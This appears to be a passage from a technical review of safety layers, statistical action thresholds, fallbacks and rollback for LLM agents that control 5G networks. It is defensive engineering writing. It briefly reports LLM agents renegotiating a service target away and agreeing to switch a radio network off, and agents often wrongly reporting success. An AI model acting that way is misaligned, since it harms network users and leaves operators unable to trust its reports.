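After each decision, xTRUCE sends a *conflict certificate* to the agents and the operator. The certificate shows how far the action fell short of each hard target and estimates how much the result would improve if the operator relaxed each limit slightly. When energy comes first, for instance, the rate floor prevents a further reduction in power. An agent can respond by revising its target, but only the operator can change the floor. The estimates are exact if the optimisation problem has a suitable mathematical form, and are only hints otherwise. Xia and Hu prove that their example network has this form under certain conditions.

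The optimiser may not finish before the deadline. xTRUCE then executes the first available action on this list:

1. The result of both stages, if the optimiser has produced and verified it in time.
2. A verified result from the first stage, if this is one of the less frequent decisions at which xTRUCE may also switch cells on or off or reassign users.
3. The previous action, if it still lies in the safe set.
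4. A baseline action, which leaves the assignment of users to cells unchanged and uses the least transmit power that satisfies the limits and floors.

The system has verified the first two actions against the current limits and rechecks the third, while the fourth is in the safe set by assumption. Any action it executes is therefore safe, however the agents behave. This argument covers each action separately, so it doesn't show that the settings eventually stop changing. AURA's second proposition addresses that question.

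### Tests with corrupted proposals

Xia and Hu simulated four cells with 20 users, three of whom had a guaranteed minimum of 2 Mbps. The agents in this test followed fixed rules, and the researchers corrupted their proposals to imitate hallucinations. Across 600 decisions at each level of corruption, xTRUCE never violated a physical limit or a guaranteed minimum.

The researchers compared xTRUCE with two alternatives. One turned the most demanding targets directly into actions, and the other also scaled those actions down to the physical limits. The scaled actions were always physically possible, but they left at least one protected user below the floor in 65 to 92% of decisions. Enforcing physical limits alone therefore doesn't protect these users. The results are weaker evidence of how xTRUCE compares with other arbiters, because neither alternative took the floors into account.

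The absence of violations is also weaker evidence than it looks. The simulator used the same rate and power models as the optimiser, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements the method correctly. The researchers tested the method only on simulated networks where the floors were achievable.

Another test raised the rate target for ordinary users from 1.5 to 24 Mbps. xTRUCE kept the shortfall for protected users near zero, while ordinary users fell up to 21.7 Mbps short of their target. When all targets had the same priority, the protected users' shortfall rose to only about 0.1 Mbps, so ranking the targets by priority made little difference in this test.

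### Tests with live LLM agents

Xia and Hu tested the certificates with two commercial LLMs. ChatGPT-5.6 Terra started with an unachievable rate target of 20 Mbps. Claude Sonnet 5 started with an energy limit of 50 W per cell, the amount an active cell uses before it transmits anything. Each model had 16 rounds to revise its request, and the researchers ran each case 20 times. In each round, the LLM received either the full certificate, a single bit showing whether the action had met its target, or no feedback from the arbiter.

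With certificates, ChatGPT's target went unmet in 24% of rounds, compared with 79% and 99% in the two modes without them. Claude's target went unmet in 29% of rounds with certificates, compared with 82% and 96% without. In the typical run, ChatGPT reached an achievable target after one round and Claude after three. Claude's request briefly became unachievable again in the second round because Claude had set its limit to exactly the previous round's power use, and normal fluctuations pushed consumption above it.

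These percentages measure how well the LLMs learned to make achievable requests, so an agent that asked for almost nothing would score even higher. They don't show how well the network served its users. The certificates are still useful, because an agent that keeps making impossible requests gives the operator no information about what it could accept.

### Speed and a test over the air

In simulations with one to six cells and five users in each, the median decision time ranged from 19 to 98 ms. At six cells, the slowest 5% of decisions began to exceed one second, the upper limit for the near-real-time loop. The optimiser produced its full result in time for every decision with one cell, but for only 71% with six. xTRUCE used a safe substitute for the rest. Six cells is a small network, so a larger one would probably rely on substitutes more often unless the operator divided it into groups.

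Xia and Hu also tested xTRUCE over the air with one indoor cell and four 5G devices, one of which had a guaranteed rate of 0.5 Mbps. The agents again followed fixed rules, and their proposals were corrupted. xTRUCE had 100 ms to make each decision and took a median of 13.3 ms. Of 540 decisions, 58 were late and another 33 were on time but had no verified result, so about 17% used a substitute. Every allocation that xTRUCE sent satisfied the limits.

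This experiment controlled PRBs but not power, because the control software had no command for power. It converted rates into PRBs using a rate per PRB that the researchers had measured once in advance. Measuring throughput at the protected device would test the floor better, particularly since Natanzi and Tang found acknowledgements from the same base-station software unreliable.

### Three assumptions behind the proof

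The proof assumes that the baseline action always exists. This is a strong assumption, because an action that follows every rule now can leave no safe action later. Suppose the factory's floor needs 1.2 W, and xTRUCE has cut its power to exactly 1.2 W to save energy. The channel then deteriorates, and the floor needs 1.6 W. In the simulation, the operator's rules allow power to change by at most 0.25 W per decision, so xTRUCE can raise it only to 1.45 W. If no spare PRBs are available either, the safe set is empty. If xTRUCE had kept the power at 1.4 W, it could have raised it to 1.6 W in one decision.

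Hobbs and colleagues call the missing property viability, meaning that a safe action must not remove every safe option in the future. xTRUCE assumes that a safe option will always remain and doesn't look ahead to ensure it. The operator could reduce the risk by exempting power increases for protected users from the limit on changes, or by keeping some power in reserve, which would use more energy.

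The second assumption is that xTRUCE has accurate information about the state of the network. If each watt gives the factory only 0.8 Mbps instead of the measured 1 Mbps, 4 W delivers 3.2 Mbps. The optimiser would still calculate that 4 W meets the 4 Mbps floor, and the certificate would record the floor as met. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still reporting and that its values are plausible. These checks would catch a dead sensor or an absurd reading, but probably not a 20% error.

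The proof also relies on the formula that converts power and PRBs into data rates, which treats interference as constant until the next measurement. Suppose a user's signal is three times as strong as the interference, and background noise is negligible. The formula gives log₂(1 + 3) = 2 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If the interference doubles before the next measurement, this falls to log₂(1 + 1.5) = 1.32, and a user who was exactly at a 2 Mbps floor receives 1.32 Mbps. In the simulations, Xia and Hu added a margin for the largest increase in interference that the limit on power changes allowed. That margin can cover interference from cells that xTRUCE controls, but not from other equipment. Larger margins would protect against more unexpected interference but leave less capacity for everyone else.

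### When a cell fails

A failed cell can make the floors impossible to meet. Suppose a neighbouring cell takes over and faces the conflict described earlier, where the ambulance service needs 25 PRBs and the factory needs 30, but the cell has only 50. The safe set is then empty, so the optimiser has no solution, the previous action is no longer safe, and the baseline action doesn't exist. xTRUCE's proof doesn't cover this case because xTRUCE can relax the agents' targets but not the operator's floors.

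Even if the neighbour has enough capacity, xTRUCE may not be able to use it immediately. It reassigns users only at certain decisions, and the baseline action leaves them where they are, so the users of the failed cell stay assigned to it until the next such decision. In the simulated network, the rules then allow at most three users to change cells at once.

The operator therefore needs to decide in advance which floors to give up first. One option is to turn the floors into top-priority targets during an emergency. If the factory and the ambulance service had equal priority and weight, and the optimiser measured shortfalls in PRBs, the squared penalty would split the five missing PRBs evenly and break both guarantees. Ranking the ambulance service first would preserve its 25 PRBs and leave the factory with 25 of the 30 it needs.

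In such an emergency, the cell could still satisfy all the physical limits by transmitting nothing. But the operator would have to suspend the rules that limit sudden changes, and transmitting nothing would not help the factory or the ambulances.

### Why a safe action can miss the intent

Keeping actions within the safe set can give most customers little protection, as the baseline action shows. It minimises power, and only protected users have a minimum power level, so it reduces everyone else's power as fast as the rules allow. If a cell gives each of its five users 2 W and can reduce each user's power by 0.25 W a second, repeating the baseline action would cut off the unprotected users within eight seconds, even though every action would be in the safe set.

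Protected users may not get what they need either. The factory's intent concerns delay, but the floors in Xia and Hu's example are data rates, which don't limit how long commands wait in a queue. An agent can request a shorter queue, but xTRUCE may relax that request because it is only a target. The operator would need a reliable way to predict delay from each action to make it part of the safe set, and SafeSlice's errors show how difficult this is. The strongest guarantees cover transmit power and PRB shares because the optimiser sets those directly.

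Agents can also renegotiate a target until it no longer serves its original purpose. In a demonstration by Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, three customers' agents had agreed on 51 Mbps when a vehicle entered an area of poor coverage. Even with every PRB, the network could deliver only 30 Mbps. The agents renegotiated the target to 13 Mbps and later agreed to switch the radio network off to save resources. A floor like those in xTRUCE would have prevented the shutdown only if somebody had set it and the network could still meet it.

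A safety layer also can't check whether an achievable target is the right one. If an LLM misreads the factory's request, xTRUCE can meet the wrong target and issue a certificate that shows no shortfall.

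## Can statistics limit the chance of a wrong action?

A safety layer can keep actions within limits that it can calculate, but many wrong actions break no such limit. For example, a controller may connect a robot to a poor cell without breaking any rule. An operator can limit how often this happens by letting the controller act only when its confidence is above a threshold set using past decisions. The resulting guarantee concerns an average, so it is weaker than a proof about every action.

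### Acting only when confident

A controller that uses *selective action* executes its choice if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise it applies a safe default, such as leaving the setting alone, or escalates the decision to a stronger model or an engineer. Suppose a controller is 92% confident that one of the factory's robots should connect to cell A. It connects the robot to cell A if the threshold is 90%, but leaves the robot's connection unchanged if the threshold is 95%.

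The confidence threshold for acting would be easy to choose if the controller's confidence were accurate. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (Kourtis and Xilouris, 2026) proves that when escalation isn't worthwhile, the controller should act if its confidence is at least as high as the default's chance of being right. For example, if the default is to stay in the current cell and that is right 70% of the time, the threshold should be 70%.

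However, LLMs' estimates of their own accuracy are often wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident LLMs had to be before they acted without asking a human. These implicit thresholds differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. An operator that lets the LLM decide when to ask may therefore get a very different policy after switching models.

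### The conformal threshold rule

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a way to set such thresholds from data. Suppose the operator has n past decisions, each with the controller's confidence and a label that marks the choice as right or wrong. For a threshold τ, let W(τ) be the number of wrong choices with confidence of at least τ. These are the mistakes that the controller would have acted on. The rule picks the lowest recorded confidence τ for which

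(W(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error limit. If no threshold qualifies, the controller never acts. Under one assumption, the probability that the controller acts on the next decision *and* is wrong is then at most α.

The proof has four steps:

1. Add the next decision to the n labelled ones and imagine that its label is known too. Let τ′ be the lowest threshold at which acted-on mistakes make up at most a share α of all n + 1 decisions.
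2. The threshold from the rule also meets this limit, because the next decision can add at most one mistake and the "+ 1" already allows for it. So τ′ is no higher than the rule's threshold.
3. Raising a threshold can only remove actions. The rule's threshold therefore permits no mistake that τ′ would prevent.
4. The order of the n + 1 decisions does not affect τ′. If the next decision is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that it is an acted-on mistake under τ′ is at most α.

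The last step assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the decisions is equally likely. Independent decisions drawn from the same unchanging conditions are exchangeable. The proof does not require the confidence to be accurate, but if confidence is only weakly related to correctness, the rule sets a high threshold and the controller seldom acts.

With α = 0.05 and 99 labelled decisions, the rule requires (W + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05, so at most four mistakes may lie at or above the threshold. Even with no mistakes, 1/(n + 1) must be at most 0.05, so the controller can't act until the operator has 19 labelled decisions. A limit of 1% needs at least 99, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999.

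The rule of three would require 60 error-free trials to support a 5% limit with 95% confidence. The conformal rule needs only 19 because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the probability of a wrong action is averaged over both the labelled examples the operator might have collected and the next decision. An unlucky set of labels can produce a threshold that is too low. The chance that the threshold permits wrong actions on more than 10% of decisions can be as high as 14% with 19 labels, but is at most about 2.5% with 99.

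### What exchangeability requires of a network

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a network, because each action changes the conditions for the next and failures tend to cluster. Labels from quiet nights are also a poor guide to rush hour.

*E2-Conditioned Finite-Horizon Effective Capacity for Public-Safety MCX over Shared O-RAN* (2026), which concerns communications for emergency services, requires that the base station's policy, the radio links in use and the resource contract not change during a mission. It also requires that load, interference, the state of the equipment, the age of measurements and the delay before commands take effect stay within the range covered by the calibration data.

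The same paper treats a whole mission as one example. Events within a mission can then depend on each other, as long as the missions are independent of each other. This is more realistic than assuming that consecutive actions are independent, but it requires more data. Under the rule above, a 5% limit would need at least 19 labelled missions.

Kourtis and Xilouris show that if conditions do change, the probability of a wrong action is at most α + d, where d is the *total variation distance* between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event involving the controller's confidence and correctness. If d is 0.1, a 5% limit becomes 15%. But the operator needs labels from the new conditions to estimate d.

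### Three typed models on a 5G testbed

Kourtis and Xilouris applied the rule to three "typed" models. These models return a probability for each option on a given list instead of writing text, so they can't give a malformed answer.

- **Jev** is a commercial model that the company TypeSafe AI runs on its own servers. The researchers used it without further training.
- **Laya** is an open model with 421 million parameters, small enough to run next to the network. The researchers fine-tuned it on the decisions in the test.
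- **AnyJev**, from Nokia Applied Research, turns an ordinary LLM into a typed model by reading the probabilities that the LLM assigns to the option letters. The LLM here was Qwen3-8B, again without further training.

The testbed combined an open-source 5G core network with emulated phones and base stations. Policies chosen by the models reached the part of the core that forwards users' data, but the testbed had no real radio and did not close the near-real-time control loop. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of 3,645 test decisions. The models had to choose a new cell for a device from 4 to 64 neighbours, decide whether a slice was breaching its SLA, and grade the urgency of a problem or the severity of an anomaly.

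| Model | Accuracy on familiar questions | Accuracy on changed questions | Decisions acted on at α = 0.05 | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, fine-tuned | 90% | 41% | 43–99% | 26 ms |
| Jev | 67% | 99% | 8–78% | 596 ms |
| AnyJev | 44% | 81% | 5–29% | 283 ms |

The latency is the time within which the model made 99% of its choices among four cells. Jev's figure includes the trip over the internet. The ranges in the fourth column cover eight kinds of familiar decision.

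On familiar questions, the rule worked about as well as the theory predicts. Across the three models and eight kinds of decision, a model acted and was wrong in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases. Kourtis and Xilouris attribute the values above 5% to the limited number of test cases. The less accurate models met the limit by acting less often.

In one case, a mild change in conditions raised AnyJev's rate of wrong actions on SLA questions above the limit, to 19.9%, although the network data had barely changed. The estimated distance d was 0.35, which gave a theoretical upper bound of 40%, correct but too loose to be much use to an operator.

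### When the question changes

The most important experiment changed the question but kept the network data and the options the same. For example, the new question was which neighbouring cell was the most heavily loaded, instead of which one a device should move to. The researchers used the threshold they had calibrated for the original question.

Fine-tuned Laya repeated the answer to its training question in 98 to 99.5% of such cases. When asked for the most loaded neighbour, it was right 0.9% of the time. It was still confident enough to act in 81% of cases, and it acted wrongly in 80% of all cases.

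The correct output format didn't help because every neighbouring cell was a valid option. Calibration didn't help because it relates confidence to correctness for only one kind of question. Suppose Laya is right in 90% of the handover decisions to which it assigns 90% confidence. Its output doesn't depend on the question, so it gives the same answer with the same confidence to questions about load, where that answer is usually wrong. No confidence threshold can therefore separate the two cases. Kourtis and Xilouris prove that a model of this kind can be wrong every time it acts.

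A program therefore has to check the type of question before it uses a threshold, and block any question that has no labels of its own. Labels for the new question would have exposed the problem by showing that nearly all of Laya's confident answers were wrong. They can also help fix it, as further fine-tuning on 100 labelled examples raised Laya's accuracy on the most-loaded question from 0.9% to 81%.

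Ordinary robustness tests can miss this failure. When the researchers reworded the familiar questions without changing their meaning, Laya's accuracy moved by at most 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy could be this stable whether a model understood the questions or ignored them. A better test changes the question so that the right answer changes too.

Jev and AnyJev did read the new questions. Their highest rates of wrong action on any new question were 14.3% and 13.7%, far lower than Laya's but still well above the 5% limit. AnyJev also used 19.6 joules to choose among four cells, compared with 1.1 for Laya, and Jev requires the operator to send network data to another company. For familiar questions, an operator may not need any of the three. A conventional model trained on the same data was 92% accurate and used half as much energy as Laya.

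### Conformal calibration elsewhere in wireless systems

Conformal risk control grew out of *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply conformal prediction to communication systems, in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*. They used it to recover data from a received signal, identify how a signal was encoded and predict the state of a radio channel.

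*Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) reviews later uses, including one in which a transmitter without a licence for a frequency has to limit its interference with a licensed receiver. The transmitter predicts a set of possible channels to that receiver and picks a power level that keeps interference within the limit for all of them. The limit holds even if the prediction model is poor, but the set then becomes large and the transmitter has to keep its power low. Similarly, a controller with uninformative confidence scores seldom acts.

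*Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment to show why a model's own confidence isn't enough. In a simulated WiFi system, interference hit one of four frequency bands, and a neural network estimated which. The receiver had resources to treat only some of the bands, so it chose the most likely ones and needed to know the chance of missing the affected one.

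The simple estimate adds up the neural network's probabilities for the untreated bands. Su and colleagues compared this with conformal estimates based on 1,000 labelled signals, and repeated the comparison 500 times. They scored each method by dividing every miss by its estimated probability and averaging over all cases. A score above 1 means the method understates the risk. For instance, a method that always estimates a 2% risk scores 2 if 4% of cases are misses. The neural network's own probabilities often scored above 1, especially when the interference was weak and hard to locate. The conformal estimates scored 1 or less in every setting and were about as accurate as the network's in individual cases.

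### Fifty wrong actions a day

If a controller makes 1,000 decisions a day, an error limit of 5% (α = 0.05) allows an average of up to 50 wrong actions a day. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) shows more generally that the expected number of wrong actions is at most α times the number of decisions. An operator that makes one decision a minute and can tolerate only five wrong policies a year needs a limit of about 1 in 100,000. Collecting the 99,999 labels needed for that limit would take ten weeks even if somebody labelled every decision, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

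The limit also counts wrong actions as a share of *all* decisions, including those where the controller does nothing. On SLA questions, AnyJev acted in about 5% of cases and took a wrong action in 4.4%. It therefore met its 5% limit even though almost nine in ten of its actions were wrong. OpenTwin's limit on unsafe approvals has the same weakness.

Bai and Jin distinguish this overall risk from the average risk per executed action, and provide methods for controlling either. The overall risk suits an operator who has a fixed limit on total errors, while the risk per action is the better measure if engineers need to trust the actions the controller takes. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that an operator should also know how often the system will act and whether the benefits of abstaining outweigh the drawbacks.

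A limit on the average doesn't prevent mistakes from clustering, either, so all 50 could happen within an hour. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of an LLM's released answers to fail an automatic check. A cluster of failures in the first week breaches the contract, even if the average later falls back within the limit.

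Khosravi and Huo's method updates the evidence for each possible threshold after every answer and uses the most permissive threshold that has enough support. With a chosen probability, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus a margin at every point in time, provided that changes in the model and data stay within certain bounds. The margin shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of released answers, so halving it takes about four times as many. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start, when a cluster of failures would do the most harm. They tested the method on medical, legal, financial and scientific questions, where a program could check each answer immediately, but many network actions have no such check.

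### Rare but severe errors

A single limit on the error rate across all decisions can hide a high error rate in a small but important category. If the category makes up a share p of decisions, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p within it. For example, if 2% of a controller's decisions affect the ambulance service, an overall limit of 1% would allow half of those decisions to be wrong, as long as the controller made no other mistakes.

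*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the fields that an LLM fills in when it calls a tool, and proposes a separate threshold and limit for each type of field. Getting enough labels is difficult. One rare type had at most 22 labelled examples, which can't support any limit below 1/23, or about 4%. In the ambulance example, the operator would need about 5,000 decisions to obtain the 99 ambulance labels for a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues combine the rarest types into one group, but this brings back some of the original problem, because low error rates in the other types can mask a high rate in one.

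Another option is to weight mistakes by the damage they do. The rule by Angelopoulos and colleagues also works for losses of different sizes, and becomes

(total loss at the threshold + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. If the worst mistake is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, and the operator wants the average loss per decision to stay below 0.05 ordinary mistakes, it needs at least 1,999 labels. It also has to know B in advance, which is hard if a wrong change could disconnect a whole region.

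Bilal and colleagues separate low-risk actions, which have a well-tested rollback, from high-risk ones such as broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits. A statistical limit suits the low-risk group better. Fifty slightly wrong power settings a day may be tolerable if the system soon corrects them, but an operator would probably want a fixed rule or an engineer's approval for changes that could cause a long outage.

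### Who supplies the labels?

The guarantee depends on how accurate the labels are. Kourtis and Xilouris took their labels from a simulator's rules, so their guarantee limits how often actions disagree with those rules. If 2% of the decisions labelled right are actually wrong, a 5% limit could allow almost 7% of actions to be wrong.

On a live network, often nobody knows what the right action was. The operator can measure a robot's delay after it moves to cell A, but not what the delay would have been in cell B. Simeone and colleagues describe conformal methods for estimating such unobserved outcomes. These methods use data from periods when the network took the alternative action, and give more weight to periods that resemble the case in question. They can't help much with an action the network has never taken in similar conditions.

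Labels from executed actions alone aren't enough either, because the operator can't tell whether to lower the threshold without knowing whether the choices below it would have been right. Engineers could label a random sample of all decisions, including those on which the controller abstained. Each type of question needs its own sample, so eight types would require at least 152 labels at α = 0.05, and considerably more for the controller to act often.

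### The cost of abstaining

A controller can meet any error limit by never acting, so the limit means little unless we also know how much work abstaining leaves for engineers. When Jev chose among four cells, it acted on 35% of decisions. At 1,000 decisions a day, engineers would have to handle the other 650, which would take almost 22 hours at two minutes each.

In *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this cost by escalating questions in stages. A small LLM near the user answers a question if its knowledge of the topic appears sufficient and its confidence in the answer is high. If its knowledge appears insufficient, the question goes to a larger LLM in the cloud. Human experts handle the rest. The system uses labelled questions to choose thresholds that keep the error rate below a limit with 95% confidence,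 which is a stronger guarantee than the average one from conformal prediction.

On multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, 100 labels were enough to keep the error rate below 30% at a lower cost than sending every question to experts. The usual method, choosing the thresholds that worked best on the labelled questions, did not reliably meet this limit. But 30% is far too high for network control. The larger LLM was itself wrong about 30% of the time, and when Hou and colleagues set a lower limit, most questions went to humans. A better LLM would reduce that number. The researchers also assumed that an expert's answer costs only 1.4 times as much as one from the cloud LLM, which probably understates the cost of an engineer.

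Escalation takes time as well. On the 5G testbed, an LLM with 8 billion parameters could write 41 tokens within a second, but its shortest answer was 47 tokens long. For decisions due within a second, the system could therefore only act or fall back on its default. The LLM also slowed down Laya, which ran on the same GPU. Laya had a new decision to make every 50 ms, but each could take 67 ms while the LLM was writing. Even one escalation every 50 seconds made 20% of Laya's decisions late.

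The default can do harm too, and the conformal rule doesn't account for this. Its proof requires a loss that never increases when the threshold rises. "Acted and was wrong" meets this condition, but "the factory missed its delay target" doesn't, because a controller that abstains more often may fail to give the factory capacity when it needs it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses like the second, the actual risk can exceed the chosen limit by almost any amount, up to the largest possible loss. An operator can therefore use the rule to limit wrong actions, but can't simply apply it to SLA violations instead.

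## What happens when the controller fails or an action goes wrong?

A *fallback* is what a system does when its controller is late, unavailable, uncertain or wrong. The default that a controller applies when it is unsure is one kind of fallback. If an action has already gone wrong, the operator also needs a way to reverse it or make up for it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, notes that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

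### When the LLM is late, wrong or out of date

He and colleagues propose fallbacks for three failures of their design, in which an LLM sets policies about once a minute.

If the LLM times out, the near-real-time RIC keeps running the last validated plan, and the slower layer retrieves the most recent vetted policy from its memory. One missed call matters little, because the plan is only about two minutes old when the next one arrives. A longer outage is more serious because demand can change in the meantime. For example, the last plan might date from 5:55 am, when the factory's robots were idle, and give the factory 10% of PRBs. The robots start at 6 am and need 30%, but the faster software may only be able to make small adjustments to the old plan. An expiry time would stop the system from using an old plan indefinitely, but the operator would have to decide what replaces it. If the LLM's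 answer arrives after the fallback has taken over, the system should discard it, because it could overwrite newer settings, as the delayed program did in the AWS outage.

If the LLM's output breaks a format rule or a resource limit, the system rejects it, applies conservative defaults and logs the rejection. No default is conservative for everyone, though. High transmit power protects service but wastes energy, and an equal split of capacity might leave the ambulance service short. He et al. put a typical LLM call at under a second, so a system that decides once a minute would have time to return the error to the LLM and retry before using a default.

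The third failure is a digital twin that no longer matches the network. The controller then takes smaller steps, relies only on live measurements and tightens its risk limits. Smaller steps slow it down, so raising the factory's share from 20 to 30% takes ten decisions in steps of 1 percentage point, instead of two in steps of 5. In simulations, removing the twin did moderate harm on average and more in rare conditions such as sudden crowds. Twins tend to drift when traffic changes quickly, so the controller may have to work without its twin just when an accurate one would help most. Live measurements can also be out of date, so the controller should check their age before acting on them.

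He and colleagues' experiments removed parts of the controller one at a time but did not inject timeouts or invalid outputs, so they provide no evidence on how well the first two fallbacks work. (xTRUCE's substitute actions, by contrast, did come into use in its tests.)

### Fallbacks that relax the rules

If the server that stores the ambulance service's guarantee goes offline and a fallback keeps the network running without that server, no check stops a controller from giving away the ambulance service's PRBs. Everyone stays connected and monitoring shows a healthy network, so engineers may not notice the problem until an ambulance needs those PRBs.

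Erman and colleagues argue that a fallback may do less or use older data, but must never silently weaken the rules on safety, authorisation or record-keeping. If the policy server fails, for example, the system could use a stored copy of the policy that is still valid to authorise a restricted mode. The system records what triggered this mode, what it permits and when it should end. It suspends any action it can't show is permitted, and calls an engineer if necessary. The drawback is that the agent may be unable to make repairs during an outage.

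A fallback can also be too strict. In February 2024, AT&T added a new element to its US mobile network during routine night maintenance. A configuration error made the network enter "protect mode", which was meant to prevent harm to other services but disconnected every device. The nationwide outage began three minutes after the change, according to findings by the US regulator, the FCC, reported in Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet*.

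### Why an acknowledgement doesn't prove an effect

To choose a fallback, the system has to determine whether its last command took effect. The OpenTwin experiments show that acknowledgements aren't reliable evidence of this. In the release of OpenAirInterface that Zhang and colleagues tested, the code that receives E2 control commands always reported success without passing the commands to the scheduler or any other part that could carry them out. Natanzi and Tang found the same fault with slice commands.

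Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which a base station could apply a command without the controller receiving confirmation, because two versions of the E2 protocol interpret the same acknowledgement byte differently. The controller might then repeat a command that had already worked.

OpenTwin's check of the scheduler avoids both errors. With srsRAN, another open-source base station, the scheduler allocated exactly the commanded number of PRBs at every setting. For example, a 30% share of 51 PRBs is 15.3, rounded down to 15.

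In the same tests, the RIC software crashed when a base station disconnected unexpectedly. A fallback that runs only in the RIC would have stopped too, so each base station also needs its own default.

### Retries and duplicate effects

If an acknowledgement gets lost, it is unclear whether the controller should send the command again. "Add 5 points to the factory's share" adds 10 if it runs twice. "Set the factory's share to 30%" is safer to repeat, unless another controller has changed the share in the meantime.

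*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often retries cause duplicates. The researchers gave agents built on two small Llama models 12 business and computing tasks, such as renewing a subscription. The agents completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the researchers dropped the acknowledgement after the server had made the change, agents that simply retried duplicated the change in 53% of trials.

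Erman and colleagues propose *idempotency keys*, identifiers that let a receiver recognise a repeated action. Adding keys reduced duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services could recognise them. Those three produced no duplicates. In three other tasks, a repeat did no harm because it overwrote the same state or the database blocked it. Even a perfect model can't determine whether a retry is safe if the service neither recognises keys nor lets the agent check what happened.

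Erman and colleagues include idempotency keys in a broader design called Reliability Assurance Intelligence, published in July 2026. The design centres on the *commit point*, the boundary between tentative planning and actions with outside effects. At this point the system durably records who or what authorised the action, its intended effect, an idempotency key if a retry is possible, and any duty to compensate for the action later. Suppose an agent reserves capacity on another operator's network for the factory and then crashes. After restarting, it can find the record and repeat the request with the same key. Without the record, it might reserve the capacity twice or leave the first reservation unused.

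A separate program, the observer, looks for gaps, such as a retry with no matching commit, in the records that each service must keep. To save storage, the system normally keeps a compact record and adds detail when it detects repeated retries or stale data, but it never drops the required records.

The paper proposes a design and a way to validate it, but reports no results. Erman and colleagues propose comparing their adaptive records with full records and with a fixed minimal set, under the same workload and injected failures. They would test five hypotheses: that adaptive recording saves storage, preserves the necessary evidence, detects problems that ordinary monitoring misses, doesn't keep switching between levels of detail, and makes duplicate effects easier to find and repair. They also specify what would refute each hypothesis. For example, the storage hypothesis fails if the adaptive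 records grow almost as large as the full ones in normal operation.

### Changes that are only partly applied

A change with several steps can stop halfway. He et al. describe a three-step response to radio interference: limit the power of the interfering cell, give the affected slice more PRBs, and adjust the handover threshold to move users to other cells. If the last step fails, the interfering cell has less power but still serves the same users, and some of them may lose their connection.

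The system can try to complete the change or reverse the finished steps, starting with the latest. If it can't restore the earlier state exactly, it can *compensate* by taking a new action to offset the effect. For example, it could cancel a reservation with another operator, although this might incur a fee. In He and colleagues' design, each type of action comes with a compensating action. Engineers have to write and test all of these, and they can also fail when used.

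When Sah and colleagues interrupted multi-step changes midway, simple retries, separate keys for each call and the agent's own log all performed very badly. A key can prevent a repeated step, but it can't make an inconsistent set of steps consistent again.

### Staged rollout and monitoring

A change can pass every check, take full effect and still harm service. A *staged rollout* limits the damage by applying the change to a few cells first. Bilal and colleagues combine this with rollback triggers, conditions under which the system reverses the change.

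The cost is time. A rollout to 300 cells in stages of 1, 10, 50 and 239, with 15 minutes of monitoring after each stage, takes an hour. Early stages can also miss rare problems. If a change harms one cell in 100 at random, the chance of seeing the problem in the first 11 cells is

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10%,

and after 61 cells it is still only about 46%.

Some harm appears only when many cells change together. If one cell goes to sleep, its neighbours can take over its traffic, but not if they are asleep too. However, limiting a change to a few pieces of equipment doesn't always limit the damage. AT&T's nationwide outage followed the addition of one network element.

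After each stage, the operator must decide whether the change caused any deterioration. Comparing the changed cells with similar unchanged ones helps the operator avoid reversing a good change when the real cause was a rise in traffic everywhere. Effects can also be slow to appear, so He et al.'s controller waits a set period before counting a change as successful. It also keeps a list of changes whose effects are still pending so that it can attribute later harm to the right one.

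Like AURA, their controller has a dwell time, during which it can't reverse a change unless a hard safety limit is at risk. A change that delays the robots' commands without breaking such a limit would therefore stay in place until the dwell time ended.

### Timed automatic rollback

A bad change can cut the connection that engineers need to reverse it. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, addresses this with a *confirmed commit*. The device applies the new configuration, then automatically restores the old one if no confirmation arrives within a set time. The default is 600 seconds, according to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*. Rules quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* also require the device to restore the old configuration if it restarts before the confirmation arrives.

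In ten minutes, the factory's robots could miss 30,000 consecutive 20 ms deadlines. A shorter timer reduces the damage but may reverse a good change before anyone has finished checking it.

The method also depends on what triggers the confirmation. If an LLM agent confirms as soon as the device accepts the change, the timer protects only against a lost connection. Agents often wrongly report success, so a separate program should measure the service before the change is confirmed. Changes to several devices need further coordination. If ten routers receive a change and the confirmation reaches only eight, the other two return to the old configuration, leaving the network with a mixture of old and new configurations.

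### When the configuration returns but the service doesn't

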